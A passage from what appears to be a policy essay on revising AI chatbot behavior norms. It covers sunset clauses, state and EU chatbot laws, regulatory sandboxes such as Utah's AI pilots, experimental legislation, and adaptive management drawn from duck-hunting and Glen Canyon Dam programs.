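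Neither outcome followed from a finding about the law's effects. The Patriot Act had powerful supporters in the government, and the weapons ban had powerful opponents in Congress. Routine renewal is not always a failure, since some laws deserve to continue. The political scientist John Finn argues that sunsets should be judged by whether they produce better information and debate, and both did poorly by that standard.

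### Choosing the date

A useful expiry date has to come after the first informative evidence and before lock-in, the point at which the effect becomes hard to undo. Counting from the day a rule or default takes effect,

observe + trace + decide ≤ expiry date ≤ time until lock-in − reverse.

In the invented example from the start, the earliest useful expiry date is month 21 and the latest safe one is month 17, so no date works. Having a comparison group from day one would move the earliest useful date to month 16, leaving a one-month window.

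An AI's values can be corrected only if the feedback loop finishes before those values are locked in. An expiry date can only stop people from putting off a decision once the evidence is available; it can't make the evidence arrive sooner.

Real windows may be just as narrow. Suppose a legislature limits how warm chatbots may be with children, and a study of how the limit affects their friendships takes three years. A child who is 13 when the law starts will be 16 at the first useful expiry date. If the limit does harm, for example by pushing lonely children toward unregulated apps, that child will already have experienced it.

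When no single date works, legislators can set two. The rule could lapse after one year unless an independent study with a comparison group is under way, and after three years unless legislators renew it in light of the results. One year is too soon to judge the rule's effects, but the early deadline would reveal a missing study two years before anyone needs the findings. Legislators can also set different dates for different provisions, because researchers can measure flattery in a chatbot's replies within weeks but loneliness among its users only much later.

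If a deadline is short, companies may wait for the rule to expire instead of redesigning their products, and expiring tax credits have had a similar effect on investment in renewable energy, according to research that Underhill and Ayres cite. Frazier adds that vague renewal criteria leave companies unsure whether a law will last.

### Which AI laws expire

Utah passed one of the first American AI laws in 2024 and gave it an expiry date of May 2025. In early 2025, after less than a year of experience, legislators postponed the date to July 2027. Because the first date came so early, the extension showed little beyond the law's continued majority support. A later bill moves the sections on the state's AI office to another part of the code and keeps the 2027 date. The office also runs a program for testing rules, a kind of temporary arrangement that the next section examines.

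New York's five-year ban on AI chatbot toys, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on November 24 (King, 2026, *New York bans AI chatbot toys*), is the clearest 2026 example. It covers the manufacture, distribution and sale of toys with built-in, internet-connected chatbots, and violations can cost up to $15,000 a day (*Hochul signs five-year ban on AI chatbot toys in New York*, 2026). When the bill passed in June, MultiState's *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing* described a task force that would study the toys' effects on children's development during the ban.

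Pairing an expiry date with a study is sensible, but the ban also removes much of what the task force needs to study. The task force will have to look at children in other states, or at families who bought the toys earlier. The toys companies want to sell in five years will probably be very different from those of 2026. If the task force finishes late, the toys become legal again anyway.

California's legislature approved a four-year moratorium on AI toys for children under 16 and sent it to the governor, according to *First-In-Nation AI Toy Moratorium Moves to Governor's Desk*, from Senator Steve Padilla's office. The bill first covered toys for children 12 or younger, and a later version covered toys for anyone under 18. An expiry date suits the bill because its drafters were still unsure which ages it should protect.

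There are many more laws about how chatbots behave. Twelve states enacted laws on companion chatbots in the first half of 2026, according to MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026). The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states. It has columns for audits, age checks, enforcement and much else, but none for expiry or review, so finding out which of these laws will lapse requires reading each one.

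A Utah bill, as introduced in 2026, would put an expiry date on some of its safety, monitoring and reporting duties (Utah Legislature). These may be the wrong duties to let lapse, because legislators need the reports to judge the rest of the law.

### New York's rule against flattering children

New York's S9051B comes closer than any of these to fixing a value choice in law. Hochul signed it on October 28, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. The New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026) bars operators from giving minors a chatbot with any of twelve kinds of feature. These include replies that "engage in flattery or sycophancy with the user", claims to be human or to have a personal relationship with the user, and the use of personal information the child gave more than twelve hours earlier.

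The definition of a chatbot covers general-purpose assistants but exempts customer service bots and some work tools. Operators may offer the forbidden features only to users whose age they have checked by an approved method, so adults who refuse the check should get the same non-flattering chatbot as children. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation. Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, notes that the penalties could also include shutting down the chatbot.

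The law does not define flattery. Adam's Law in California forbids only flattery out of proportion to the context, but New York's text has no such qualification, so a cautious company might stop its chatbot from praising a child's good essay. People disagree about whether that would be bad for children, and there is little evidence.

S9051B nevertheless has no expiry date, review clause or required study. The attorney general must run a website for complaints, a form of passive monitoring that will mostly catch visible faults. The attorney general can also add features that simulate companionship to the list of banned features, but the law provides no way to remove one that turns out to be harmless or useful. If the ban on flattery is a mistake, undoing it will require getting a repeal through both houses and past the governor.

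Researchers could still learn from the law because it starts on one date in one state. They could compare changes among teenagers in New York with changes among teenagers in neighboring states, as Braghieri and colleagues did with colleges and Facebook. They would have to survey both groups before January 1, and companies would have to avoid applying New York's version everywhere. Frazier recommends *sunrise clauses*, which delay a law until the regulator can enforce it. A similar clause could delay a law until the first survey is complete.

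### Review duties in Europe and China

Article 112 of the EU's AI Act requires the European Commission to review the lists of prohibited and high-risk uses every year, and other matters, such as governance, every four years. The Commission has to propose changes only if it considers them necessary, and the Act has no general expiry date.

Schrepel (2026), in *Adaptive Regulation*, asked how well such provisions prepare EU law for change. Schrepel, a law professor in Amsterdam, scored eight EU digital acts from 2022 to 2024 against fourteen criteria. These cover whether anyone observes a law's effects, what triggers a revision, how lawmakers can carry it out, and which institutions learn from the results. Schrepel's *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation* (2025) summarizes the findings:

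- About three-quarters of the acts require some data on their effects, but only the Digital Services Act requires real-time monitoring, and only for very large platforms.
- Six use phrases such as "where appropriate" that turn a review into an option.
- Two, the AI Act and the Chips Act, go beyond vague calls to assess a law's impact, with set indicators or a duty to develop an evaluation method.
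- In all eight, only the Commission can start a revision. National authorities can at most advise.

Reviews typically come every three to five years. Schrepel would let several bodies start one when a measured threshold is crossed.

Schrepel also shows why broad wording can't replace revision. The draft AI Act of 2021 sorted systems by intended purpose, such as health care or education. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, had no single purpose, so lawmakers had to add a chapter on general-purpose models. This was fairly easy only because the Act had not yet passed.

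The fourteen criteria measure a law's text, which may matter less than political will. The EU amended the AI Act through ordinary legislation in July 2026, two years after adopting it, but not in response to observed effects.

China's "Interim Measures" for generative AI took effect in August 2023 and contain no expiry date. The title suggests that regulators expect to replace them, but the rules remain in force if nobody does.

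| Rule | Expires | Duty to review its effects |
|---|---|---|
| Utah, sections on the AI office | July 2027 | Not tied to the expiry date |
| New York, ban on AI toys | After five years | Task force, in the June version |
| New York, S9051B | No | None |
| EU AI Act | No | Yearly for some lists, every four years for other matters |
| China, generative AI measures | No | None |

Legislators have put expiry dates on a new state office and on bans on a single kind of product. The rules on how chatbots talk to people mostly seem to be permanent, although their effects are slower and harder to predict.

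### An expiry date for a default

A company could also put an expiry date on a behavior norm. Suppose it makes its chatbot warmer in January 2027 and announces that the change will lapse two years later unless the company publishes results from a holdout group and approves the warmer default again. This is similar to provisional authorization, but it needs no regulator and a company could start immediately.

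The company would first have to decide what the chatbot returns to, and because models change so often, this fallback would have to be a level of warmth on a standard test. The older level is not necessarily better for people. Underhill and Ayres mention a proposal to make the fallback deliberately unattractive so that legislators have a reason to act. Similarly, a company's product managers would have a strong reason to finish the study on time if the fallback were a plain, neutral tone that they disliked.

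Sunset clauses are weakest at renewal, because a product team that likes the warmer chatbot would decide whether to keep it, probably with few people present, as in the House of Commons debate of 2006. The company could instead let an outside panel decide whether the evidence meets a standard published before launch. The company would also have to hold firm when users who had grown used to the warmth objected to losing it.

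Expiry dates would also stop prompting careful review if every norm had one. A company with 100 norms on two-year terms would have to review about one a week, and its staff would soon renew them by habit. It would do better to set expiry dates only for the few defaults that might cause harm slowly, such as warmth, agreement with users in personal quarrels, and how much the chatbot remembers about a user's private life.

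Some norms should not expire. If a rule against encouraging self-harm lapsed because a committee ran out of time, people could die before anyone restored it. Anyone who wants to change such a rule should have to justify the change.

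## Experimental laws and regulatory sandboxes

An expiry date makes legislators review a rule, but if the rule covered everyone, they can compare its effects only with what came before. Experimental legislation avoids this by applying a rule, or an exemption from one, to some people or places for a limited time. Ranchordás (2021), in *Experimental Regulations and Regulatory Sandboxes*, gives the example of a speed limit that rises by 20 km/h at weekends on a few highways. Officials would compare traffic and air quality there with those on highways that kept the old limit, and then extend the change, alter it or drop it.

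### Permission to treat people differently

An experimental law deliberately treats similar people differently, which would normally violate the principle of equal treatment. In 1993 France's Constitutional Council accepted experiments on condition that legislators defined their scope precisely and set out how an evaluation would be used to decide what happened to them afterwards. Since 2003, Article 37-1 of the French constitution has allowed experimental provisions with a limited purpose and duration. Article 72 has let local authorities depart from national rules on similar terms, except where the essential conditions of a public freedom or constitutional right are at stake.

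Germany puts experimentation clauses into ordinary statutes. Its Passenger Transportation Act lets authorities exempt new kinds of transport from some rules for a few years, and Hamburg used this to allow Moia, a service whose shared minibuses have no fixed routes.

Ranchordás argues that only the expected knowledge can justify treating people unequally under an experimental law. If so, an experiment that can't teach anything is legally weak as well as unscientific, because it puts some people under a worse rule for nothing.

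### Assigning rules by lottery

In *Randomizing Law* (2011), Michael Abramowicz, Ian Ayres and Yair Listokin argued that governments should go further and test many laws by random assignment, as researchers test medicines. They also suggested that legislators could agree beforehand to let the result decide the policy.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission came close to this in 2005, when it suspended its limits on short selling, in which investors bet on a falling share price, for about 1,000 companies. It chose them by ranking some 3,000 companies by trading volume and taking every third one, so the rest made a good comparison group. The commission dropped the limits for everyone in 2007. But the experiment had run in a calm market and showed little about how the limits would work in a panic. In 2010, after the financial crisis, the commission brought back a milder version.

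A lottery gives everyone the same chance of getting the better rule, but the losers still live under the worse one, usually without the consent that patients in a drug trial give. People may also behave differently when they know that a rule is temporary.

Listokin had argued in *Learning Through Policy Variation* (2008) that governments should often try risky but reversible policies first, because they can keep the successes and drop the failures. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a cautious policy gains 2 points a year for certain. A bold one has a 40% chance of gaining 10 a year and a 60% chance of losing 6, an average gain of 0.4. Over ten years the cautious policy gains 20 and the bold one, if irreversible, only 4 on average. But if the government learns the truth after *n* years and switches to the cautious policy when the bold one has failed, the expected total is

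0.4n + (10 − n) × (0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 2) = 52 − 4.8n.

If the evidence arrives after one year, that comes to 47.2, more than twice the cautious policy's total. The advantage disappears if the evidence takes longer than about 6.7 years. Listokin's argument can therefore favor caution when social effects are slow to appear, and more strongly if a failed policy's damage continues after the switch.

### A good experiment and a bad one

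In 2017 and 2018, Finland ran one of the better legal experiments. Under a temporary law, 2,000 randomly chosen unemployed people received €560 a month, which they kept if they found work. From November 2017 to October 2018, they worked 78 days on average, about six more than a comparison group that stayed on ordinary benefits. They also reported more satisfaction with life (7.3 against 6.8 out of 10) and less loneliness.

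The employment figures came from official registers that covered everybody. The loneliness figures came from a survey at the end, which only 31% of recipients and 20% of the comparison group answered. The evidence is therefore weakest on loneliness, the outcome that matters most for chatbots. The government also tightened the rules for other unemployed people in 2018, which makes the extra six days harder to interpret. Still, anyone can see what the experiment compared and where the comparison is weak.

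Ranchordás describes how the Netherlands deregulated dentists' prices in 2012 under a law that it called experimental. The law covered the whole country, so there was no control group, and political pressure ended it early, before anyone could tell whether it would work.

In another Dutch experiment, universities could treat PhD candidates as students on scholarships instead of employees. According to Ranchordás, only the University of Groningen wanted to take part. Years later, nobody could say whether the scholarships had affected results, and the Groningen students resented having worse terms than colleagues elsewhere.

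In 2019, France's Council of State, which advises the government on legislation, reviewed two decades of French experiments and found similar faults in most of them, such as contradictory goals and poorly built samples. Authorities sometimes extended a measure to everyone before the evaluation was finished, and some experiments served only to support decisions already made.

Ranchordás requires at least a stated hypothesis, a comparison group observed at the same time, and criteria for evaluation. She doesn't expect lawmakers to copy clinical trials, and she accepts volunteers if the group is representative. The Council of State added that officials should plan data collection before launch, ideally with matching data from places outside the experiment.

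### What happens in a sandbox

A *regulatory sandbox* lets selected companies test a product under a regulator's supervision, often with some rules relaxed. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened the first in the mid-2010s for financial technology. *The Bathtub of European AI Governance* (Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 70 jurisdictions have followed.

Companies apply to enter a sandbox. In finance, they typically had to show a real innovation, a benefit to customers, a need for the sandbox and enough money to run the test. The regulator might waive a fee or a license requirement, or only give advice. British sandboxes lasted 6 to 12 months and French ones up to two years.

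A sandbox is usually a poor experiment because the regulator picks a few promising firms and has no comparison group. The results may reflect those firms more than the rule being tested. France's financial regulator also objected that sandboxes exempt some innovative companies from rules that similar competitors outside must still follow.

The EU's AI Act is the first law to require sandboxes. Every member state must have at least one running by August 2, 2027, a year later than first planned, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The Commission's AI Office may also open an EU-wide one that gives priority to smaller companies (CADE Project's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*).

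Companies that follow the agreed plan and the regulator's guidance in good faith are not fined under the AI Act, but Deckenbrunnen and colleagues report that some fear penalties under other laws, such as the rules on medical devices. The technical testing these researchers describe covers properties of the system, including accuracy, security, energy use and bias, but not its effects on users.

### Utah's laboratory

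Utah has the most developed American program. The state's Office of AI Policy can sign an agreement that relaxes a state rule for one company's product for 12 months, and can extend it twice, for at most three years in total. Utah Code's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Act* (2024) requires each agreement to list the safeguards, the limits on use, what consumers will be told and what the company must report. It also requires the office to audit the company regularly.

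The Utah Office of AI Policy studied mental-health chatbots first. Its *2024 Year-end Accountability Report* (2024) lists a survey of licensed professionals, a listening tour, panels and focus groups. In December 2024 the office signed its first agreement, with ElizaChat, which makes an app for teenage students. If the app strayed into conversations that require a therapist's license, the company would have 30 days to fix the problem (Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Mitigation Agreement with ElizaChat*).

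Legislators passed H.B. 452, a law on mental-health chatbots, in early 2025. It requires chatbots to disclose that they are chatbots, limits the use of personal data and protects companies that develop these tools responsibly. Future of Privacy Forum's *Chatbots in Check* credits the office's discussions and the ElizaChat agreement with helping to shape the law. Legislators learned quickly from the agreement, but it was only about three months old, so they could learn where the rules were unclear and very little about how students fared.

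The Utah Office of AI Policy's *ElizaChat* describes a phased rollout across school districts that evaluates how the app talks to students, how it spots risks and how it refers serious cases to adults. The company must also report on "outcomes", which could mean many things. The pilot could show more if the state randomly chose which districts started first, as Mexico did with the Progresa villages. The state could then compare students with and without the app at almost no extra cost.

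The office has measured prescription renewals most thoroughly. In its pilot with the company Doctronic, an AI system decides whether to renew a prescription that a doctor has already written. Over the first five months, reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of its recommendations to renew and thought 31% of its refusals were too cautious, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The sample was small, and the figures came from the company's own doctors.

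The AI's agreement with doctors is a proxy for patients' health. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents but no robust evidence of benefits, since most outcome measures were due in later phases. Checking safety first is reasonable, but a pilot that has to renew its permission every year may run out of time to measure benefits.

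Another pilot, for psychiatric prescriptions, requires more than 98% agreement over the first 250 requests, which a doctor reviews in advance, and more than 99% over the next 1,000 (Utah Office of AI Policy's *Utah's First-in-the-Nation Regulatory Innovation*). Even if none of the first 250 requests harmed a patient, the 3/n bound would rule out only harm rates above about 1 in 83.

Utah has changed Doctronic's terms as it learned. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* reports that Doctronic first needed 250 renewals in total before doctors could stop approving each one in advance, and now needs 250 for each group of medicines. The office also removed flecainide, one of the heart drugs that increased deaths in the CAST trial, from the approved list.

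Oversight has gone less smoothly. The state's medical licensing board learned of the Doctronic pilot only after it had started, and in April 2026 called for its immediate suspension. The office then formed a joint working group with the board and began an independent review. In October it approved three more health pilots that could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review (Vaidya (2026), in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*).

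### Federal waivers

Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act, introduced in September 2025, would let companies apply for waivers from federal rules that impede their AI products. Steptoe's *A Proposed Framework for Enforcement Discretion Could Significantly Advance Deployment of AI* describes two-year waivers, renewable up to ten years. If the agency responsible for a rule did not respond by the deadline, usually 90 days, the law would presume it had no objection. Companies would have to report harms within 72 hours (Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Unveils SANDBOX Act to Ease Federal AI Rules*). Congress would receive regular reports on how often agencies had waived or modified rules.

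The Center for American Progress's *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse* calls the bill a way to deregulate broadly. In August 2026, 78 organizations asked the Senate to remove "AI Innovation Labs" from the CLARITY Act, a bill mainly about digital assets, because the labs would let companies test AI under looser supervision (PYMNTS's *Coalition Opposes AI Sandbox Proposal in CLARITY Act* (2026)).

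A ten-year waiver would last long enough for slow effects to appear, but a count of waivers and a list of sudden harms would not capture them.

| Program | Longest exemption | What it mainly measures | Effects on users over months |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU sandboxes | Set case by case | Technical properties and compliance | No specific duty |
| Utah's laboratory | 3 years | Safety, agreement with professionals, complaints | Planned for later phases of some pilots |
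| SANDBOX Act (proposed) | 10 years | Reported harms, number of waivers | No specific duty |

### Testing two rules on political advice

Suppose a country can't agree on what a chatbot should do when someone asks which party to vote for. It could follow a neutral norm, explaining each party's positions and declining to choose, or an advisory norm, asking what the user cares about and naming the party that fits best. The country has 200 regions, and a lottery assigns 100 to each norm. All large chatbots take part, because otherwise people could switch to one that doesn't.

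The main outcome should be one that supporters of both norms would accept. Before the trial, a panel of residents could give their views on ten issues, and researchers would work out which party fits each person best. After the election, they would ask how people voted and count how many chose their best-fitting party. If 70% do so under the neutral norm and 73% under the advisory one, detecting the difference takes about 3,500 people per norm. With 100 people per region and a correlation of 0.01 between people in the same region, the required sample doubles to about 7,100 people, or 71 regions, per norm.

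This outcome favors the advisory norm because that norm aims directly at a match. Researchers should therefore also test whether people can explain their choice without the chatbot, and track each party's vote share and the spread of opinions in each region.

The panel should consist mostly of people who already ask chatbots about politics. If only one resident in five does so, a 3-point effect on those people shrinks to 0.6 points in a sample of all residents, and the trial needs 25 times as many people to detect it.

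The two norms should run for two years, from 18 months before a national election to six months after it, with a survey every six months. With six months to prepare and six to analyze the results, the full loop takes three years. That covers only one election, and if people gradually stop weighing arguments for themselves, the change may take several elections.

Spillover is the hardest problem, because people discuss politics across regional borders. If the effect travels entirely through these conversations, and a third of each person's conversations are with people under the other norm, the measured gap falls from 3 points to 3 × (2/3 − 1/3) = 1, and the trial needs nine times as many people to detect it as reliably. Using larger regions and leaving out residents near the borders would help, but people would still argue online, and parties could still change their national campaigns to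 suit the advisory chatbots. A small measured gap would therefore be weak evidence that the choice of norm hardly matters.

The trial could also change the result of a close election if the advisory norm moved even one voter in a hundred toward the same party. A government that assigned the norms would be influencing what voters hear about itself. In France, a local experiment might also fall under the exception for public freedoms in Article 72. It would be safer for companies to run the trial with independent researchers, starting with local referendums on questions such as whether to build a swimming pool. The results might not carry over to national elections, where people already have party loyalties and hear about politics from many other sources.

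## Adaptive management and responses agreed in advance

The proposed trial of political advice would compare two norms once and then end. Adaptive management makes such comparisons part of running a system, so that each decision also tests the ideas behind it. The Canadian ecologist C. S. Holling set out the approach in a book he edited in 1978, and the fisheries scientist Carl Walters treated it mathematically in 1986.

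In adaptive management, managers first write down competing models of the system, each predicting the result of every available action. They act, monitor the result, shift their confidence toward the models that predicted it best, and act again. Many programs described as adaptive skip the first step. Johnson and Pine's 2026 preprint, *Governing for Learning*, describes restoration programs that collect data for years without a written hypothesis or a rule for what will change if the results are disappointing.

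### One count, two models

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a manager chooses each year between a long and a short duck-hunting season. Under the *additive* model, hunting deaths come on top of natural ones, and the spring count after a long season should be about 7 million ducks. Under the *compensatory* model, hunters mostly shoot ducks that would have died that winter anyway, and the count should be about 8 million. Weather and survey error make counts vary around the prediction with a standard deviation of 0.5 million.

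A long season is worth 10 points if the compensatory model is right and nothing if the additive model is right. A short season is worth 4 points either way. The manager initially considers the two models equally likely, so a long season is worth 5 points on average and looks like the better choice.

The spring count comes in at 7.2 million. Bayes' rule multiplies the old odds by how much more probable that count is under one model than under the other. For a bell-shaped error, each probability is proportional to e raised to minus half the squared distance from the prediction, measured in standard deviations:

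new odds = 1 × e^(−0.08) / e^(−1.28) ≈ 3.3.

Confidence in the additive model rises from 50% to 77%. A long season is now worth only 0.23 × 10 = 2.3 points, so the manager switches to a short one.

This manager learns *passively*, choosing whatever looks best now and learning from the result. But a short season gives almost no information about which model is right. If the two models predict 7.9 and 8.1 million after a short season, a count of exactly 7.9 million would raise the probability of the first model only from 50% to 52%. Even if the compensatory model is true, chance alone would produce a first count below 7.4 million about 12% of the time, and a count that low would make the manager switch. The manager might then restrict hunters for years with little chance of finding out that this was unnecessary.

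*Active* learning means choosing an action partly for what it will reveal. Suppose the manager starts out 65% confident in the additive model. A long season is worth 3.5 points and a short one 4, so a passive learner picks short seasons and collects 40 points in ten years. If a single long season could settle the question, an active learner would expect

3.5 + 9 × (0.65 × 4 + 0.35 × 10) = 58.4.

Real counts are too noisy to settle much in one year, so the gain would be smaller. The calculation also assumes that one bad season does no lasting damage.

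Researchers differ in how they use the terms "passive" and "active" adaptive management. Westgate, Likens and Lindenmayer (2013) point out in *Adaptive management of biological systems* that Walters and Holling called it passive when managers improve a single model over time and active when they test several. Active learning usually costs more and yields more information, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Adaptive Management for Ecosystem Restoration*. A company with a holdout group is learning actively, because it keeps some users off its preferred default only to gain information. It can also run both versions at once, which the manager of a single duck population can't do.

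### How the United States sets duck seasons

The US Fish and Wildlife Service has used adaptive management to set duck-hunting seasons since 1995, the year after a political controversy over the seasons. For mallards, the main species, the agreed objective is to maximize the total harvest over the long run. Regulators choose among a closed season and three open ones, called restrictive, moderate and liberal.

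Williams and Brown (2018), in *Double-Loop Learning in Adaptive Management*, describe four rival models of the mallard population. The models differ on whether hunting deaths add to natural ones and on how strongly crowding reduces breeding. Survey crews count the mallards and the prairie ponds where they breed. Analysts then calculate the best hunting season for every combination of mallard and pond numbers, given the current confidence in each model, and publish the results as a grid.

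The figures below come from the 2025 grid in the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Adaptive Harvest Management* (2024). They apply to the Mississippi region when there are 5 million ponds and the previous season was liberal.

| Mallards counted | Season | Days | Ducks per hunter per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 million | Liberal | 60 | 6 |
| 5 million | Moderate | 45 | 6 |
| 4.5 million | Restrictive | 30 | 3 |
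| 4 million | Closed | 0 | 0 |

The crews counted 6.61 million mallards and 5.16 million ponds in 2024, so the grid prescribed a liberal season. The program's main achievement is that hunters, states and conservation groups can see beforehand what a bad count would lead to, and few public programs have kept up anything like it for three decades.

The program's learning has been patchier. By 2007 the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service put 90% of its confidence in the models where crowding has a weak effect. Its confidence in the models where hunting deaths add to natural ones was 58% in its *AHM Report 2005* and 60% two years later, which it called "equivocal". Still, Johnson (2011), in *Learning and adaptation in the management of waterfowl harvests*, reports that the updated confidence weights led to a more conservative policy than in the early years.

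One likely reason for the slow progress is that hunting seasons have hardly varied. They have been liberal since 1995, according to the Arkansas Game and Fish Commission. Nobody has observed the harvest under the current moderate or restrictive seasons, so predictions of it rest partly on judgment. Managers taking an active approach might have tried a shorter season to learn from the results. But Johnson (2002), in *Conditions and limitations on learning in the adaptive management of mallard harvests*, calculated that the passive approach should perform nearly as well, given the models, objectives and options considered.

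That calculation may soon face a harder test. The 2026 mallard estimate was the lowest in 33 years (Split Reed, *Mallard Population Estimate Hits 33-Year Low*, 2026). Ducks Unlimited's *Waterfowl Season Outlook* still predicts another liberal season in 2027–28, because its experts blame drought and lost wetlands far more than hunting. They may well be right, but thirty years of similar seasons are weak evidence of what a shorter one would do.

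The program's objective has also caused trouble. Johnson and Williams (1999), in *Protocol and practice in the adaptive management of waterfowl harvests*, called unresolved value judgments the greatest threat to the program. Managers later realized that hunters cared more about taking part and enjoying the hunt than about the total number of ducks shot. The size of the harvest was therefore a poor measure of what people wanted, and counting ducks could not have revealed this.

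The feedback loop has also become slower and less secure. The Service now sets each season's rules the previous autumn, before the spring count, although its simulations suggest that this does little harm. The pandemic stopped the 2020 and 2021 counts, so analysts had to use model estimates instead. In the Harvest Management Working Group's *2023 Annual Meeting Report* (2024), state representatives complained of shrinking survey budgets, and two of the program's scientists spoke of "an emerging crisis".

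### The floods at Glen Canyon Dam

Managers of the Colorado River have had more difficulty. Glen Canyon Dam, upstream of the Grand Canyon, traps most of the sand that used to build the canyon's beaches. In 1996 the federal government released a week-long artificial flood from the dam to rebuild them. New sandbars appeared within days, but many eroded within months.

The flood and later measurements taught researchers that the river carries away most of the sand from side streams within months. They had assumed that it piled up on the riverbed for years, until a flood lifted it. Since 2012, a protocol has therefore tied floods to how much sand the side streams have recently delivered, much like a trigger.

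There is only one dam, so nobody can compare flooded and unflooded canyons. Westgate and colleagues note that researchers there have to judge competing models by how well each explains what happened after a release. That is difficult when several things change at once. Between 2003 and 2006, crews removed non-native trout to protect a native fish, the humpback chub. Chub numbers improved, but drought had also lowered the reservoir and warmed the river, which helps chub too.

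Other disputes were about values. Water that bypasses the turbines in a flood generates no electricity. Zuni leaders objected to killing fish at a place sacred to their people, and no monitoring result could have resolved that objection. In 2021 the side streams delivered enough sand for a flood, but the government held off because the reservoir was so low.

Non-native smallmouth bass are now a threat below the dam. Johnson and Pine write that institutions in this position tend to want one authoritative prediction, but would do better to state rival hypotheses and decide in advance how the evidence will change what they do.

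### Why so few programs run experiments

The most quoted figures on adaptive management come from Walters (1997), *Challenges in adaptive management of riparian and coastal ecosystems*, which draws on 25 planning exercises he took part in over 20 years. Seven led to fairly large experiments, and only two of those had adequate controls and replication. Most of the other 18 exercises disappeared without a visible result or got stuck refining their models.

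Walters gives four reasons:

- **Modeling replaced experiments.** Agencies hoped that a more detailed model would make a test unnecessary. But past data often fit several models that predict very different things. Lake trout in the Great Lakes collapsed when fishing and parasitic sea lampreys were both increasing, so the record can't show how much each contributed.
- **Experiments looked expensive or risky.** Walters replies that carrying on as before has costs too. Environmental groups wanted cooling towers on the Hudson River that might cost $1 billion. Even a 10% chance of having to build them is an expected cost of $100 million, while an experiment with the timing of power plant shutdowns would have cost several million a year.
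- **Staff protected their own programs.** Researchers and managers saw experiments as a threat to existing work.
- **Environmentalists disagreed among themselves.** On the Great Barrier Reef, groups bitterly opposed a test of how fishing affects reefs, and wanted more reefs closed instead.

An AI company has a large cost advantage, since it already runs A/B tests all the time. The first reason applies more directly, because the company could easily substitute replayed conversations, a form of modeling, for a test on users.

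Westgate and colleagues searched the scientific literature up to 2011 and found 1,336 articles on adaptive management. Only 61 claimed to carry it out, in 54 projects. Of these projects, 27 reported quantitative results and 13 compared the results with an underlying model. Eight of the 13 ran for less than ten years. The small share of articles that claimed to carry it out doesn't measure how often adaptive management fails, because many articles only discuss the idea, and an agency can run a good program without publishing anything. Walters's count of how 25 plans turned out is better evidence on failure, though it reflects one man's experience.

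In 2007 Walters returned to the question and blamed a lack of leaders willing to carry a program through. Johnson and Pine argue that the failures are predictable. A manager who announces a test admits to uncertainty, may later have to admit that an earlier decision was wrong, and will probably have left the job before the benefits arrive. Agencies also promote cautious people, so over time more of their leaders avoid tests. Johnson and Pine recommend giving one trained person responsibility for the whole process, keeping a permanent record of each decision and its reasons, and rewarding managers who change course in response to evidence.

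Their argument rests on experience and a few cases, and they do not test it against programs that had the same incentives and succeeded. It does fit the case of GPT-4o, where testers' doubts had no formal weight in the decision to launch, which other measurements supported.

### The defenders' reply

Williams and Brown (2013), in *Adaptive Management*, accept that successes are rare but describe four programs that work, including the duck program. The most instructive is in Delaware Bay, where red knots, a migratory shorebird, eat horseshoe crab eggs. Conservationists blamed crab fishing for a decline in red knots and wanted the fishing stopped. Fishermen thought the cause was something else, and the data were variable enough to support either side.

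Both sides joined a process built on three models. In the first, crab numbers affected both the birds' survival and their breeding. In the second they affected mainly breeding, and in the third they affected neither. Each year managers set the crab catch based on their current confidence in each model, then count the birds and update that confidence. People who disagreed about the facts could therefore agree on a procedure. Denali National Park in Alaska similarly uses three models of how hikers affect nesting eagles to decide each year which sites to close.

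Williams and Brown call these programs successful because every part of the cycle is in place and new knowledge feeds into decisions. Their descriptions give no figures on whether the birds are better off. Williams and Fred Johnson helped develop the duck program, so their favorable view deserves some caution, though both have written openly about its faults.

Defenders of adaptive management also say many failed programs should never have used it. Johnson and Pine would first ask whether the decision recurs, whether managers control the system, whether people can agree on measurable objectives, and whether managers can act on what they learn. A chatbot's defaults easily pass most of these tests, since companies release new models every few months and control the defaults. Agreeing on measurable objectives is much harder, as it would be for a confirmatory study.

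### Fixing the response beforehand

A trigger guards against the temptation, present in all these programs, to reconsider the rule when bad news arrives. The duck grid is in effect a set of triggers, because each count leads to a stated season. With Makena, nobody had agreed in advance what a failed trial would lead to, which is partly why the FDA took about four years to act on a clear trial result.

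A trigger shortens only the deciding step of the feedback loop. In the invented example at the start, a trigger alone would not bring the loop under the 18-month deadline, but a trigger and a comparison group together would cut it from 22 months to 14.

Lori Bennear and Jonathan Wiener, who study regulation at Duke University, distinguish automatic from discretionary adjustment. Under automatic adjustment, a rule changes by a formula set in advance, as when US Social Security payments rise with inflation. Under discretionary adjustment, officials look at the evidence and decide. Automatic adjustment is faster and harder to lobby against, but it works only if the people who wrote the formula foresaw the situation. Officials with discretion can respond better to surprises, but discretion is easier to abuse.

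In 2010 Lawrence McCray, Kenneth Oye and Arthur Petersen surveyed US environmental, health and safety regulation for *planned adaptation*, in which a program both produces new knowledge and revises its rules in response. They found only a handful of examples. National air quality standards are a case of planned revision. The law requires the Environmental Protection Agency to review them every five years, although the agency has often missed the deadline.

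The duck program shows several ways in which triggers fail:

- **The threshold is out of reach.** When states in the Mississippi region ranked options for the northern pintail, a duck near its record low, most preferred one that would close the season only below about 1 million birds. The lowest count on record was 1.78 million, and the program's model put the sustainable level at about 1.5 million. The states' own biologists noticed the problem and had serious reservations.
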